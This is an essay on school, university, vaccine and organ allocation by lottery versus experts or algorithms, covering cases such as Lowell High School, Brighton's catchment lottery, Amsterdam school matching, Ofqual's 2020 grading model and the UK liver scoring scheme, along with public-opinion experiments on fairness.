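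A lottery can still cause trouble when applicants don't know about it in advance. In 2020 the pandemic forced the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam to cancel its second selection round, and it ranked 37 percent of its medical candidates by weighted lottery instead. The minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer quote a headline in which the university "blunders" with the lottery and an applicant protests that "it's about our future." These candidates had expected to compete for their places, whereas Groningen's applicants knew the rules beforehand and could apply elsewhere if they disliked them.

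Schools that use lotteries may also make it legally harder for other schools to keep selecting. Guido Terpstra of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights argues that schools which select must monitor whether they admit more men, or fewer students with a migration background, than a blind lottery would. If a rejected applicant can make it plausible that a procedure disadvantages a group, the school has to prove that it is not discriminating. Terpstra thinks such a case has become easier to bring now that some schools use lotteries and the others have to defend selecting. No applicant appears to have won such a case yet.

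### Lowell High School

For more than a century, San Francisco used grades and test scores to admit pupils to Lowell, one of the top-performing public high schools in the United States. According to EdSource's *Elite public high school in San Francisco now open to all*, less than 2 percent of Lowell's pupils were Black and less than 12 percent were Latino, compared with 8 percent and 32 percent across the district.

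In October 2020 the school board suspended the old criteria for one year. SFUSD's *Board of Education Approves Lowell High School Admissions Change for Incoming Class* (2020), a school district press release, gives a practical reason: the pandemic had left the district without the grades and scores it normally used. Early in 2021 the board made the change permanent, so Lowell would use the same lottery as nearly all the other high schools in the city.

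Opponents sued, and late in 2021 a judge ruled that the board had broken California's open-meeting law, a fault unrelated to the merits of lotteries. The order allowed the board to correct the mistake by giving proper notice and voting again (SFUSD, 2021). The board did so in December, voting four to three to keep the lottery for another year.

A few months later, voters recalled three board members. Miller's *San Francisco school board restores merit based admission system* (2022) links the recall to a campaign by parents who were unhappy with the board's social justice goals. On 22 June 2022 the board voted four to three to return to grades and tests, against the superintendent's advice, according to Local News Matters' *SF Board of Education votes to return merit-based admissions to Lowell* (2022). The change applied from the 2023–24 school year, after the lottery had chosen two entering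 classes.

SFist's *Post-Recall School Board Reinstates Lowell High's Merit-Based Admissions* (2022) notes that the lottery had made Lowell more diverse, which was one of its supporters' aims. But the two sides also disagreed about what kind of school Lowell should be. Kevine Boggess, the board's vice president, asked why the district should have a public school "that is considered superior to others." For someone who thinks it should not, a lottery is the obvious way to fill Lowell. People who value Lowell as an academic magnet think a lottery abolishes the school they wanted, even for the pupils who win places.

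### Brighton's tie-breaker

*Researching school admissions* (University of Brighton, 2017) explains that before 2008, popular secondary schools in Brighton and Hove, on England's south coast, mainly took the children who lived closest. Critics called this "selection by mortgage" because parents could buy a house near a good school. The council then divided the city into six catchment areas and allocated places at oversubscribed schools by lottery among the children in each area.

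Many newspapers were appalled by the scheme, but the national schools adjudicator rejected 51 objections from parents and approved it. *Ballots in School Admissions*, a 2007 report, found that school ballots elsewhere were always used alongside other criteria, and that public concern abroad was about who entered them, not whether they were fair.

The first results were disappointing. The Jewish Chronicle's *Lottery* (2008), quoting *The Times*, reported that 22 percent of children missed their first choice, up from just over 16 percent. The rise doesn't prove that families were worse off. Under the distance rule, families had little reason to name a school whose places all went to children living nearby, so the new system may have encouraged them to ask for the school they wanted.

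University of Bristol's *Catchment areas undermine hopes for Brighton lottery* reports that the reform produced clear winners and losers but did not markedly reduce social segregation, because catchment boundaries still largely determined which school a child could attend. Allen, Burgess and McKenna's published study, *The short-run impact of using lotteries for school admissions*, found some increase in the sorting of pupils between schools. The lottery was fair among eligible children, but the council had set the boundaries that determined eligibility.

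The scheme later survived an attempt by Michael Gove, the education secretary, to restrict such lotteries. The leader of the local Labour group, quoted by Brighton and Hove News, defended the scheme, saying it had raised the number of parents who got their first preference. In 2015–16 the council commissioned research into how families experienced it.

### The Amsterdam pupils who wanted to swap

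About 8,000 Amsterdam children move to secondary school each year, and about one in eight does not get their first choice, according to Dialogic's *Central allocation and matching 2017* (2017). Until 2015, a child who lost the lottery at a popular school might find their next choice already full, so it could be better to apply to a school where they were more likely to get a place. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (2015) estimates that about 8 percent of pupils applied to a school other than the one they liked best.

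In 2015 Amsterdam's schools switched to deferred acceptance, a method that removes this incentive. Pupils rank the schools, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the best lottery numbers and turns away the rest, who move on to the next school on their lists. Places become final only when these moves stop. The city held a separate lottery for each school, which caused the trouble.

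Suppose Anna, Bram and Carla apply to three schools, North, South and East, with one place each. Anna prefers South, then North. Bram and Carla both prefer North, then South. Nobody wants East. North's lottery puts Anna first, Carla second and Bram third. South's lottery puts Bram first, Anna second and Carla third.

1. Anna applies to South, and Bram and Carla apply to North. North keeps Carla and turns Bram away.
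2. Bram applies to South, where he has a better number than Anna, so Anna loses her place.
3. Anna applies to North, where she has a better number than Carla.
4. Carla applies to South, loses to Bram and ends up at East.

Anna is now at North and Bram at South, and each would rather have the other's place. Some Amsterdam families in this position went to court for permission to swap, but the judge refused. The economist Hessel Oosterbeek lists the judge's main reasons in a blog post, *The Amsterdam court rules on school choice* (2015): swaps would harm pupils higher on the waiting lists, they would make the system unusable in future, and the rules had been clear.

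Carla's case shows what the judge meant about the waiting lists. She wanted North and had a better number there than Bram, so a swap would let him in ahead of her. The point about future years is presumably that if pupils could trade places, they would have a reason to list popular schools they did not want, just to trade them.

The judge's reasons are good, but Anna and Bram would understandably find them baffling, because a swap would make them both better off and leave Carla where she was, at East. A single lottery for all schools prevents the problem, because pupils then in effect choose in the order of their numbers. Whichever of Anna and Bram came first would have taken the place they preferred. The drawback is that a child with a bad number has it at every school.

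Brighton had built swaps into its lottery rules. Hawker, the city's director of children's services, explained in *Placed by chance* that after the random ranking the computer could swap pupils' places to give more of them their first preference. This gave everyone the same access to swaps, whereas the Amsterdam families wanted an exception after the draw.

The association of Amsterdam's secondary schools changed the procedure for 2016 after the protests but kept a lottery. Dialogic's *Satisfaction survey central lottery and matching for secondary education in Amsterdam* (2025) describes a system that still combines pupils' preferences with a lottery.

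### Why some lotteries last

| | What was scarce | What the lottery replaced | Who lost by it | How long it has lasted | What ended or saved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch medical schools, national lottery | Medical training | Open entry with the right diploma | Qualified applicants, including some of the best | About 1975 to 2017 | Ended by anger over top students and a wish to reward motivation |
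| Dutch medical schools, since 2025 | Medical training | Tests of knowledge and personality | Applicants good at the tests or coached for them | Since 2025, at three schools fully and one in part | Too early to tell |
| Lowell | Places at an elite school | Grades and test scores | High-scoring pupils | Two intakes | Ended by a board vote after a recall |
| Brighton and Hove | Places at popular schools | Distance from the school | Families living close by | Since 2008 | Saved by the adjudicator, and softened by catchment areas |
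| Amsterdam | Places at popular schools | An older lottery that rewarded tactics | Pupils with bad numbers | Since 2015 | Saved by a court ruling and a redesign |

Lowell, Brighton and Amsterdam fit the idea that lotteries last longer as tie-breakers than as replacements for merit, but the Dutch medical schools do not. The national lottery could pass over an applicant with a 9.6 in favour of one with a 6.1, and it still lasted about forty years. Groningen replaced selection with a lottery and met hardly any protest. The Dutch schools may have differed from Lowell because the Dutch treated the school diploma as the real qualification, so they could regard everyone who held it as roughly tied. Lowell's reputation rested on grades, and its former pupils were among those who sued.

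The evidence here doesn't suggest that lotteries last longer when the losers have decent alternatives. The Lowell lottery collapsed even though pupils who missed out went to one of the city's other high schools, as most San Francisco teenagers did. Dutch applicants who lost for good gave up a much larger income, yet their lottery endured. Being able to apply again probably mattered more to the Dutch than the quality of the alternatives.

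The third explanation, that lotteries last when no group loses an established advantage, fits the cases better. Lowell's lottery took away a route that ambitious families had used for generations, while the Dutch lottery of the 1970s made entry harder for everyone. American charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of the local district, also fit. Federal law makes its charter grants conditional on holding a lottery when more children apply than a school can take, and at a new school no group has an established advantage to lose. But charter lotteries are also tie-breakers, and children who lose them keep their places in ordinary schools, so charter schools cannot show which of the three explanations matters.

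Brighton is the exception, because its lottery survived even though families near popular schools lost something valuable. The catchment areas let those families keep part of their advantage. Also, the adjudicator who approved the scheme did not have to face voters, whereas Lowell's lottery depended on one vote on a board of seven. Some of the differences in how long lotteries last may therefore have less to do with what the public thinks of chance than with how easily the losers can replace the people who chose the lottery.

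## Whom do people want to decide: a draw, an expert or a machine?

School board recalls and pupils' strikes show the views of people who felt strongly enough to act. In experiments, researchers can ask everybody else too, and can change one thing at a time, such as who decides. They have run many experiments on lotteries and many more on software, but hardly any on both.

### A thousand nurses and five hundred vaccines

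For *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and only 500 vaccines. They ran the survey between November 2020 and May 2021, as the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived. Half of the respondents read that the clinic would put the nurses' names in a large container, shuffle them and draw 500. The other half read that an independent committee of expert physicians, who knew none of the nurses, would study their medical histories and select the 500 they believed would benefit most. Respondents rated how appropriate the plan they read was, from 0 to 100.

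The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61. Because the sample was large, the margin of error on this 24-point gap is only about three points. The committee scored higher in every country, but the lottery's score varied far more between countries than the committee's did.

| Country | Lottery | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| India | 62 | 70 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| Australia | 44 | 64 |
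| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| Spain | 29 | 61 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Chile | 21 | 51 |
| All 14 countries | 37 | 61 |

In India the gap was small enough to be due to chance. In most of the other countries, the most common score for the lottery was zero, so many people rejected it outright even though the average was 37.

Right-leaning respondents gave the lottery 50 on average and left-leaning ones 28. Buchstein claims that the left is suspicious of chance, and these figures fit that claim better than the German polls did. But the figures pool fourteen countries, and right-leaning respondents also rated the committee higher than left-leaning ones did. Thomas and colleagues also have no political position on record for about a quarter of the respondents.

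The description of the committee gave it some advantage over the lottery, so these results may not apply to lotteries in general. The physicians had no connection with the clinic, so respondents had no reason to worry about favoritism, the danger that Stone thinks a lottery guards against. The physicians were also looking for the nurses who would benefit most. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have implied that experts can identify those nurses precisely, and that the gap might have been smaller if people had known how uncertain such judgements are.

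The story also did not make the nurses' claims equal. A committee that reads medical histories would presumably find some nurses older or sicker than others, and then Fumagalli would also want the doctors to choose. So the experiment shows that people prefer an impartial and competent expert to chance when claims may well differ. It does not test the cases in which philosophers defend lotteries, where claims are nearly equal. It also concerns a single good, and people may feel differently about school places.

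Thomas and colleagues review other surveys that also found lotteries unpopular in medicine. In one, 515 people ranked eight principles for sharing out scarce resources and put lotteries last. In another, with representative samples in four countries, the public was divided. Some people wanted doctors to use every available criterion, while others wanted them to use none and decide by lottery or order of arrival.

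People may act differently after losing than they say they would in a survey. Thomas and colleagues cite work by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and others on people who were passed over for a vaccine and offered it later. They were 22 percent more likely to refuse it if they had lost a lottery than if they did not know how the choice had been made. Refusal was higher still when the first doses had gone to groups such as high-risk people living in group housing. Perhaps people who learn that others had a stronger claim conclude that they do not need the vaccine much themselves, while losing a draw gives them no reason to think so.

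### Equal reasons, but no coin

An older set of experiments is more useful for testing nearly equal claims. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) told Dutch students about a car crash that brings a woman of 69 and a man of 32 to a hospital with one free intensive care bed. The man caused the crash, which favors saving the woman, but he probably has more years ahead of him, which favors saving him. Some students judged which reason was stronger. Others had to decide who got the bed, and could choose the woman, the man or a coin toss.

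Fifty-nine percent of the students who weighed the reasons thought them equally strong, but only 17 percent of those who had to decide chose the coin. Keren and Teigen found a similar gap when two patients needed one kidney. The gap shrank in a dispute over whose name should come first on an article, and disappeared when two friends were choosing an evening out.

| Decision | Called the reasons equally strong | Chose the coin |
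|---|---|---|
| Intensive care bed | 59% | 17% |
| Kidney | 53% | 26% |
| First author of an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theater or concert | 42% | 52% |

In a study by Keren and Teigen, 36 percent of 45 students thought a coin toss fair, and 17 percent of a separate group of 58 would use one. People often cite these figures together, but because the groups were different, they do not show that anyone rejected a method they thought fair. The 17 percent also looks unusually low. In three later experiments, Keren and Teigen put almost the same choice to new students, and between 23 and 31 percent took the coin. Over all four groups the share is 49 out of 199, or about 25 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and 36 percent. The paper's subtitle calls the coin "inappropriate but fair," but most of these students seem to have thought it both inappropriate and unfair,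 since those who rated it from 0 to 10 gave it about 3 for both fairness and acceptability.

Students' support for a lottery depended heavily on how it was worded. When the third option was to "toss a coin," 30 percent chose it, compared with 67 percent when it was to "use a random device" and 78 percent when it was to give both victims an equal chance. Some of the students who liked the idea of an equal chance may not have pictured a draw. Even so, people seem much more willing to accept Broome's principle than a draw that carries it out. Thomas and colleagues described a container and shuffled names, which probably lowered the lottery's score, but a government that holds a real draw cannot avoid such details.

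Comparing cases also made the coin more acceptable in a tie. In another version of the story, the victims were two middle-aged women and nobody was to blame, so there was no reason to favor either. Students who read only this version rated the coin as low as students who read the original. But students who had just rated the original gave the coin 5.5 out of 10 for acceptability for the two women, while those who read the stories in the opposite order gave it only 1.7 for the old woman and the young man. It seems that people recognize a tie as a reason for drawing lots only after seeing a case that is not a tie. Respondents to the vaccine survey read one story each, so they could not make this comparison.

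Keren and Teigen also in effect tested Stone's argument, by making the doctor a distant relative of one of the kidney patients. The coin's average acceptability rose from 3.7 to 5.5, as Stone would expect, since suspicion of the decision-maker makes chance more attractive. Surprisingly, though, the students gave about 6 out of 10 to the doctor who simply gave the kidney to his relative, so they found even open favoritism at least as acceptable as the coin.

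### When the chooser has money at stake

Students who imagine a hospital have nothing at stake, unlike the players in the laboratory bargaining games of *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005). In one game, both players would gain from a deal but preferred different ones, and one player could accept or reject the other's proposal. Players accepted a proposal to settle the matter by a fair draw about as often as a proposal for a fair division. In another game, a random device made the offer, and players accepted a lopsided offer more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it was biased.

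This is consistent with the vaccine survey, where people disliked a perfectly fair draw, because someone can prefer a doctor to a draw and still prefer a fair draw to a loaded one. The players were comparing a fair draw with a loaded one and had no expert to ask instead. Kennedy and the other critics of the 1969 draft lottery made the same comparison when they complained that the capsules were badly mixed.

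Bouacida and Foucart (2022), in *Rituals of Reason*, let people choose the procedure themselves, with money depending on it. They paid 1,324 online workers to take part and offered half of each group a bonus of $1.60. The group voted on how to pick the winners. One option was always a lottery, in which people won by having the right sequence of odd and even digits in a state lottery drawn the next day. The alternative was one of these:

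- Rock-paper-scissors over five rounds, with all the moves fixed in advance.
- Guessing which of two paintings one of the researchers preferred, five times over.
- A formula that turned a time of day into a code and ranked people by its digits. The rules were long, and most of the text stayed hidden until someone clicked on it.

None of these methods measured anything useful, and nobody could predict the results. Players who expected to do well did no better than the others, yet 61 percent voted for rock-paper-scissors or the paintings over the lottery. Only 43 percent preferred the formula.

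The name of the study comes from Elster, who wrote: "Rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason." Rock-paper-scissors is such a ritual because it looks like a contest of skill. To test whether people wanted this appearance of merit, Bouacida and Foucart told some players, after they had chosen their moves, that the worst half would get the bonus. Support hardly changed. Either people value the ritual and care little whether it rewards the best players, or they overlooked the strange rule. Bouacida and Foucart cannot rule out the second explanation, which seems at least as likely, given that the median participant spent under five minutes on the whole task.

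In August 2023 Bouacida and Foucart (2024) repeated the experiment with 577 people who were broadly representative of the American population. This time 78 percent preferred rock-paper-scissors to the lottery, and 56 percent preferred the arbitrary formula to the lottery. The formula lost narrowly in one experiment and won narrowly in the other, so the public is probably about evenly divided between an open draw and a formula that nobody understands. Few people were indifferent, though, and only 18 of the 577 would have switched to the other procedure without being paid. On average people wanted about $1.40 to switch, although a 50 percent chance of the $2 bonus was worth only $1. Some of them had probably misunderstood the question, but that probably doesn't explain all the answers.

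If the voting in these small-bonus experiments is any guide, applicants may prefer a hiring program that measures nothing relevant over an honest draw, as long as the program looks like an assessment. The program's popularity would then not be evidence that it deserved acceptance.

France may have shown the same preference on a national scale. Bouacida and Foucart report that between 2009 and 2017 the state assigned students to universities with an unpublished algorithm and used lotteries to break ties on oversubscribed courses. After heavy criticism, the government replaced the system in 2018 with one that uses many more criteria. The central algorithm is now public, but when Bouacida and Foucart wrote, the universities did not disclose how they ranked applicants.

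### An algorithm against a lottery

Studies of people's opinions of software have mostly left lotteries out. Some ask people to judge an algorithm on its own. Johnson and Zhang's *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (2025) includes in this group the 2018 work of Reuben Binns and colleagues and later papers by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman on whether people regard algorithmic decisions as legitimate. Other studies, such as Min Kyung Lee's in 2018, compare the algorithm with a person. The studies are also hard to combine because, as the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke and colleagues, 2021) shows, some are about fair procedures and others about fair results. At least two of those it lists measured fairness with a single question on a five-point scale, one with 99 participants and the other with 394.

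Johnson and Zhang thought this left out the methods that institutions really use. In November 2021 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, including 4,378 who were or had been parents of school-age children. Respondents read about a school district that had too few tutors for the pupils who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The district was considering an algorithm that predicts which pupils will have to repeat ninth grade. Each respondent read that the district currently used one of four other methods, and said whether that method or the algorithm was fairer. All the methods took account of family finances and school performance.

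| Current method | Parents who called the algorithm fairer |
|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% |
| Simple rule, such as an income cut-off | 61% |
| Requests from parents | 56% |
| School counselor's judgement | 54% |

The lottery did worst by a wide margin, and about four in five parents preferred the algorithm to it, whatever their education or politics. Most of them said a lottery does not consider need enough. One wrote that "picking a lottery may miss a student that really needs it." But the lottery gave needier pupils better odds. Several of the parents quoted wrote as if it were pure luck, so they may have missed this advantage or thought it too small.

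Johnson and Zhang expected well-off parents, who are good at getting schools to respond to them, to favor a system of parent requests over the algorithm. Instead, 70 percent of parents with a college degree thought the algorithm fairer than requests, compared with 40 percent of those with a high school education or less. Only 32 percent of conservatives thought the algorithm fairer, compared with 62 percent of liberals. One explanation is that less educated and conservative parents trust a family's knowledge of its own child more than official data.

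Respondents then learned that the algorithm had no past grades for children who had moved between districts. It therefore wrongly rated these children, who often came from poorer families, as low need and never gave them a tutor. Most of the parents who had called the algorithm fairer now thought that the district should not use it. Low-income and less educated parents turned against it most strongly. Averages can hide such differences, since a model can keep majority support while the people it harms reject it.

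The district did not offer to repair the algorithm, and the parents were now asked which method the district should use instead of which was fairer. So their change of mind is not quite comparable with the reaction to the faulty draft lottery of 1969, when critics wanted a better lottery. The stakes were also fairly low, since the benefit was tutoring. The survey took place a year before ChatGPT came out, so the parents may have had less experience than parents have now of what software gets right and wrong.

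### Decisions that seem to need judgement

A popular explanation, which came from Lee's 2018 study, is that people's acceptance of machines depends on the kind of task. According to *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022), participants in that study thought algorithms were as fair as people at mechanical tasks, such as processing data, but less fair at tasks that call for human skills, such as subjective judgement. Pfeuffer and colleagues' online experiment with 929 people supports this explanation. It covered four situations in which an AI allocates something scarce, some more mechanical and some more human, and the kind of task influenced people's opinions.

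Johnson and Zhang's result fits less neatly. A small majority of parents chose the algorithm over the counselor to decide which child needs a tutor, although Johnson and Zhang had expected them to want someone who knows the child. Perhaps parents doubt that a busy counselor knows their child. If so, the nature of the task matters less than whether people believe that somebody will actually exercise judgement.

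The same idea helps to explain why people dislike lotteries in hospitals. They expect a doctor to have reasons, and a doctor who tosses a coin seems to be neglecting the job. Keren and Teigen give the example of a New York judge who tossed a coin to decide whether a man should spend 20 or 30 days in jail. The judge's critics did not say that either sentence was wrong, but officials still censured him. In football, people accept a coin toss to decide who kicks off, but they objected in 1968 when one sent Italy past the Soviet Union into the final of the European championship. Although the match was tied on every measure the sport had, people still wanted the players to decide it, and the organizers later replaced the coin toss with penalty kicks.

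People who agree that somebody should use judgement may disagree about which factors to consider. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, showed 747 online workers, mostly American, pairs of imaginary people and asked which one should get a service or lose it. The workers thought it fair to consider a poor upbringing when allocating affordable housing but not when allocating a COVID-19 drug. They favored older people for palliative care and younger ones for life-saving treatment. Democrats gave more to other Democrats and paid more attention to upbringing. Nearly everybody ignored race when it was listed, but they responded to criminal records, which in the United States reflect racial inequality.

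The parents' enthusiasm for targeting may be weaker than it looks. Johnson and Zhang defined need for them as the risk of repeating ninth grade, and few people would object to that definition. A real district has to choose its own, and parents who like the idea of a model that finds the neediest children may dislike the model their district buys. A simple lottery gives parents less to disagree about, though they can still argue over who belongs in the pool.

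### Winning, losing and having a say

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) randomly varied what online workers learned about an algorithm, including whether it had decided in their favor. People rated the process fairer when it had, and this effect was larger than the opposite effect of learning that the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups. Pfeuffer and colleagues also found that a favorable result was the strongest single influence on whether people thought an AI was fair, trusted it and wanted to use it.

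The experimental results are awkward for research on procedural justice, since they strengthen the suspicion that some of Tyler's respondents in Chicago called a procedure fair because they had done well out of it. In the experiments, the researchers decided who won, so the result itself must have changed what people thought of the procedure.

The other surveys are also limited because they covered people who had not yet lost anything. Nobody in the vaccine survey was one of the nurses, the parents did not know whether their own child would get a tutor, and the online workers voted before they knew who had won the bonus. People in that position can consider what would be fair in general, which is probably the right question for choosing a policy, but their answers don't predict how the losers will feel afterward. Vernooy's supporters in the Netherlands knew the odds before she applied, and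 they turned against the lottery after she lost.

People accept a lottery more readily when they have some control over it. In Bouacida and Foucart's experiment, 50 percent of players voted for the lottery when they could pick their own odd and even digits, compared with 39 percent when they received a ready-made sequence. Picking digits cannot change anyone's odds, so people seem to want a part in the procedure even when they gain nothing by it. This counts against Thibaut and Walker's idea that people want a say only because it might sway the result. But choosing digits gives people much less of a say than a hearing does, and a drafted man would probably not feel better because he had picked his own capsule.

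Having a say should matter more when it can change the result. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* describes another experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used Spliddit, a website that works out how to divide goods fairly. People thought the division was fairer after they had a chance to adjust it, alone or in a group discussion. The parents who preferred a system of requests may have done so for a similar reason, since it is the only one of Johnson and Zhang's methods in which a family can speak up.

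Keren and Teigen showed that people grow less willing to use a coin as a decision becomes more serious. They softened the crash story by giving the hospital a modern unit with an 80 percent chance of survival and an old one with 40 percent, so that the coin toss no longer meant certain death for anybody, but this made no difference. Large stakes also reduce support for lotteries that hand out burdens. In a Swiss survey that Keren and Teigen cite, only 26 percent of people thought a lottery was an acceptable way to choose the site of a nuclear waste dump, and 76 percent of Germans called a draft by lot unjust. None of the experiments with models described here changed the seriousness of a decision while keeping everything else the same, so a dislike of machines in serious matters could just as well be a dislike of machines in matters of judgement.

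### The experiment that nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have compared people's views of a draw, a human and a model allocating the same good under the same conditions. Johnson and Zhang come closest, but each of their respondents compared the algorithm with only one alternative, so none compared the lottery with the counselor. If 81 percent of parents prefer the algorithm to the lottery, 46 percent prefer the counselor to the algorithm, and their preferences are consistent, then at least 27 percent must prefer the counselor to the lottery. The true figure is probably much higher, but the survey can't confirm that.

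A better experiment would give each person one procedure, as Thomas and colleagues did, and add a model to their draw and committee. Respondents would learn how often the committee and the model make mistakes, because otherwise they would be comparing a draw, whose odds they know, with an expert or a machine that they may imagine to be perfect. Half of the respondents would read that the candidates' claims were almost equal, and the other half that some were clearly stronger. That would show whether people reject lotteries in general or only when a draw might leave out someone in greater need.

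Everyone would also rate the procedure before and after learning whether they had won. That would test Wouters and colleagues' expectation that losing a draw hurts less than losing an assessment. If losers' ratings fell less for the draw than for the model, that would count in the draw's favor, even if people liked the model better at the start.

A study comparing three procedures, two kinds of claim and two results would need twelve groups. If individual scores varied as much as in the vaccine survey, by about 34 points around the average, researchers would need about 730 people in each group, or roughly 8,800 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Thomas and colleagues questioned almost twice as many.

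## Does the case for lotteries carry over to machines that judge?

Governments have sent men to war and children to schools by lot without telling any of them why they were chosen or asking what they had to say. If that can be acceptable, perhaps people should also accept software that selects them just as impersonally. The argument has four steps:

1. People accept some decisions that come without reasons or a hearing, such as the result of an admission lottery.
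2. They accept these decisions because the procedure is impersonal and impartial.
3. A decision-making model is impersonal, and it can be impartial.
4. People should therefore accept a model's decisions, even without reasons or a hearing.

### Why people accept a draw

People do accept some lotteries. Dutch applicants to medical school lived with one for about forty years, though San Francisco gave up the one at Lowell High School after two, and most Germans called a draft lottery unjust before anyone had drawn a number. Officials can explain why they are holding a lottery, and parents in Brighton could object to the rules before they took effect. The only thing officials can't explain is why one child won and another lost, because there is no reason. But when a model turns somebody down, it does so because of facts about her, so an official who refuses to explain the result is withholding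 a reason that exists.

It is harder to show that people accept lotteries because they are impersonal and impartial. Prices are too, since anyone's money is accepted, yet few people today would let rich families buy their sons out of a draft, as they could in France in the 1850s. An army that called up its tallest men first would also be following an impersonal rule. Lotteries also appeal because everyone in the pool gets a known chance, which is what matters to Broome, and because losing reveals nothing about the loser. A model that simply ranks people offers neither advantage. Respondents to the vaccine survey preferred doctors who read medical records to an impersonal draw, so most of them can't have valued impersonality above all.

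The argument also shifts between two meanings of "impersonal". A procedure can be impersonal because no official's wishes decide the case, or because it ignores who the candidates are. A lottery is impersonal in both senses. A model can keep an official's wishes out of individual cases, but it works by taking account of who the candidates are. Stone defends lotteries because they exclude every reason, so this defence doesn't cover a procedure that uses reasons to decide.

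Finally, the argument moves from what people do accept to what they should accept. Television viewers accepted the 1969 draft lottery for a few weeks because they had not seen officials pack the capsules.

Models can also fail to be impartial, even when they apply the same rule to everybody. Britain has two well-documented examples, one concerning exam grades and the other donor livers.

### England's exam grades in 2020

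In March 2020 the government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Students still needed grades, especially those taking A levels, the exams that English universities use to select students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by England's exams regulator, explains how officials produced them:

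1. Teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have got and ranked the students in each subject.
2. A statistical model predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject. It used the school's past results and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students had.
3. The exam boards fitted students to the predicted grades in the order of their teachers' ranking.

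Suppose the model predicts two A grades for a history class of twenty, and the teacher has awarded five. The two top-ranked students keep their As and the next three get Bs. The third student may have done excellent work all year, but the model uses only her rank and how students at her school usually do.

Officials had a reason for adjusting the teachers' grades. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. If the teachers' grades had stood, the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7 percent to 13.9 percent in a single year. The education secretary had also directed that results should be, as far as possible, similar to those of earlier years.

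Students received their results on 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1 percent were lower than the teacher's grade, 58.7 percent were the same and 2.2 percent were higher. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more. The effect on the share of grades at A or above differed by type of school:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Rise in points | Rise relative to 2019 |
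|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 | 11% |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 | 7% |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | 1.2 | 3% |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 | 1% |

Private schools gained more than twice as many percentage points as comprehensives, but relative to their 2019 results the two gained about equally. Colleges had the most to complain about, because their results hardly rose.

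Class size probably explains much of this. No statistical model can reliably predict grades for a handful of students, so where a school had fewer than 15 in a subject, officials gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades. Latin, which few students take, ended up 19.7 points above the statistical prediction for grades at A or above, while mathematics ended up 0.4 points above it. Private schools presumably teach more of the small classes, and colleges more of the large ones.

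Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compares the teachers' grades with the final ones and finds similar adjustments across socio-economic groups, so it would be too simple to conclude that the model disadvantaged poor students. Richer students lost more at the top grades, and poorer students lost more at the lower grades. But a student at a large college whose A became a B could still complain that someone in a private school's Latin class of four had kept her A.

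In both the 1969 draft lottery and Ofqual's grading, officials applied one procedure to everybody and unintentionally produced an uneven result. The lottery made men born in December more likely to be drafted, but birthdays have little to do with anyone's place in society. Ofqual's procedure gave the largest gains in points to private schools, which were already ahead, and each student received her grade as a judgement of her ability.

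Ofqual dropped the model within days, and students received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). A year later, Ofqual conceded in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) that the approach "did not command public confidence". It could retreat so quickly because grades are not scarce. Officials can raise one student's grade without lowering another's, but they could not improve one man's draft number without worsening someone else's.

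### The liver score

Donor livers are scarce, and a patient who isn't offered one may die. Until 2018 the United Kingdom allocated livers by region, and doctors at each transplant centre offered them according to need. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a page by NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that runs the system, describes the national scheme that replaced this. The scheme aims to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit from it. It applies mainly to livers from brain-dead donors, while livers from other donors still go to transplant centres, which choose the patient.

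For most patients, the order of liver offers depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. Software uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how long the patient would live with the liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if she declines, it goes to the patient with the next-highest score.

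This put the young at a disadvantage, even though they have more years to gain, because the software counted only the next five years, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Nearly all kinds of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of those five years after a transplant. Suppose Ruth, who is 65, would live for one year without a new liver, and Tom, who is 30, would live for three. Ruth's score is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 years and Tom's is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, so Ruth gets the liver. She gets it even if she would live another 12 years after a transplant and Tom another 35, a gain of 11 years for her and 32 for him, because the score ignores everything after the fifth year.

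The developers chose five years because data for longer periods were not readily available. A patient group pointed out the consequence for younger patients in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues don't know why nobody acted on the warning, but suggest that the developers may not have realized how large the effect would be.

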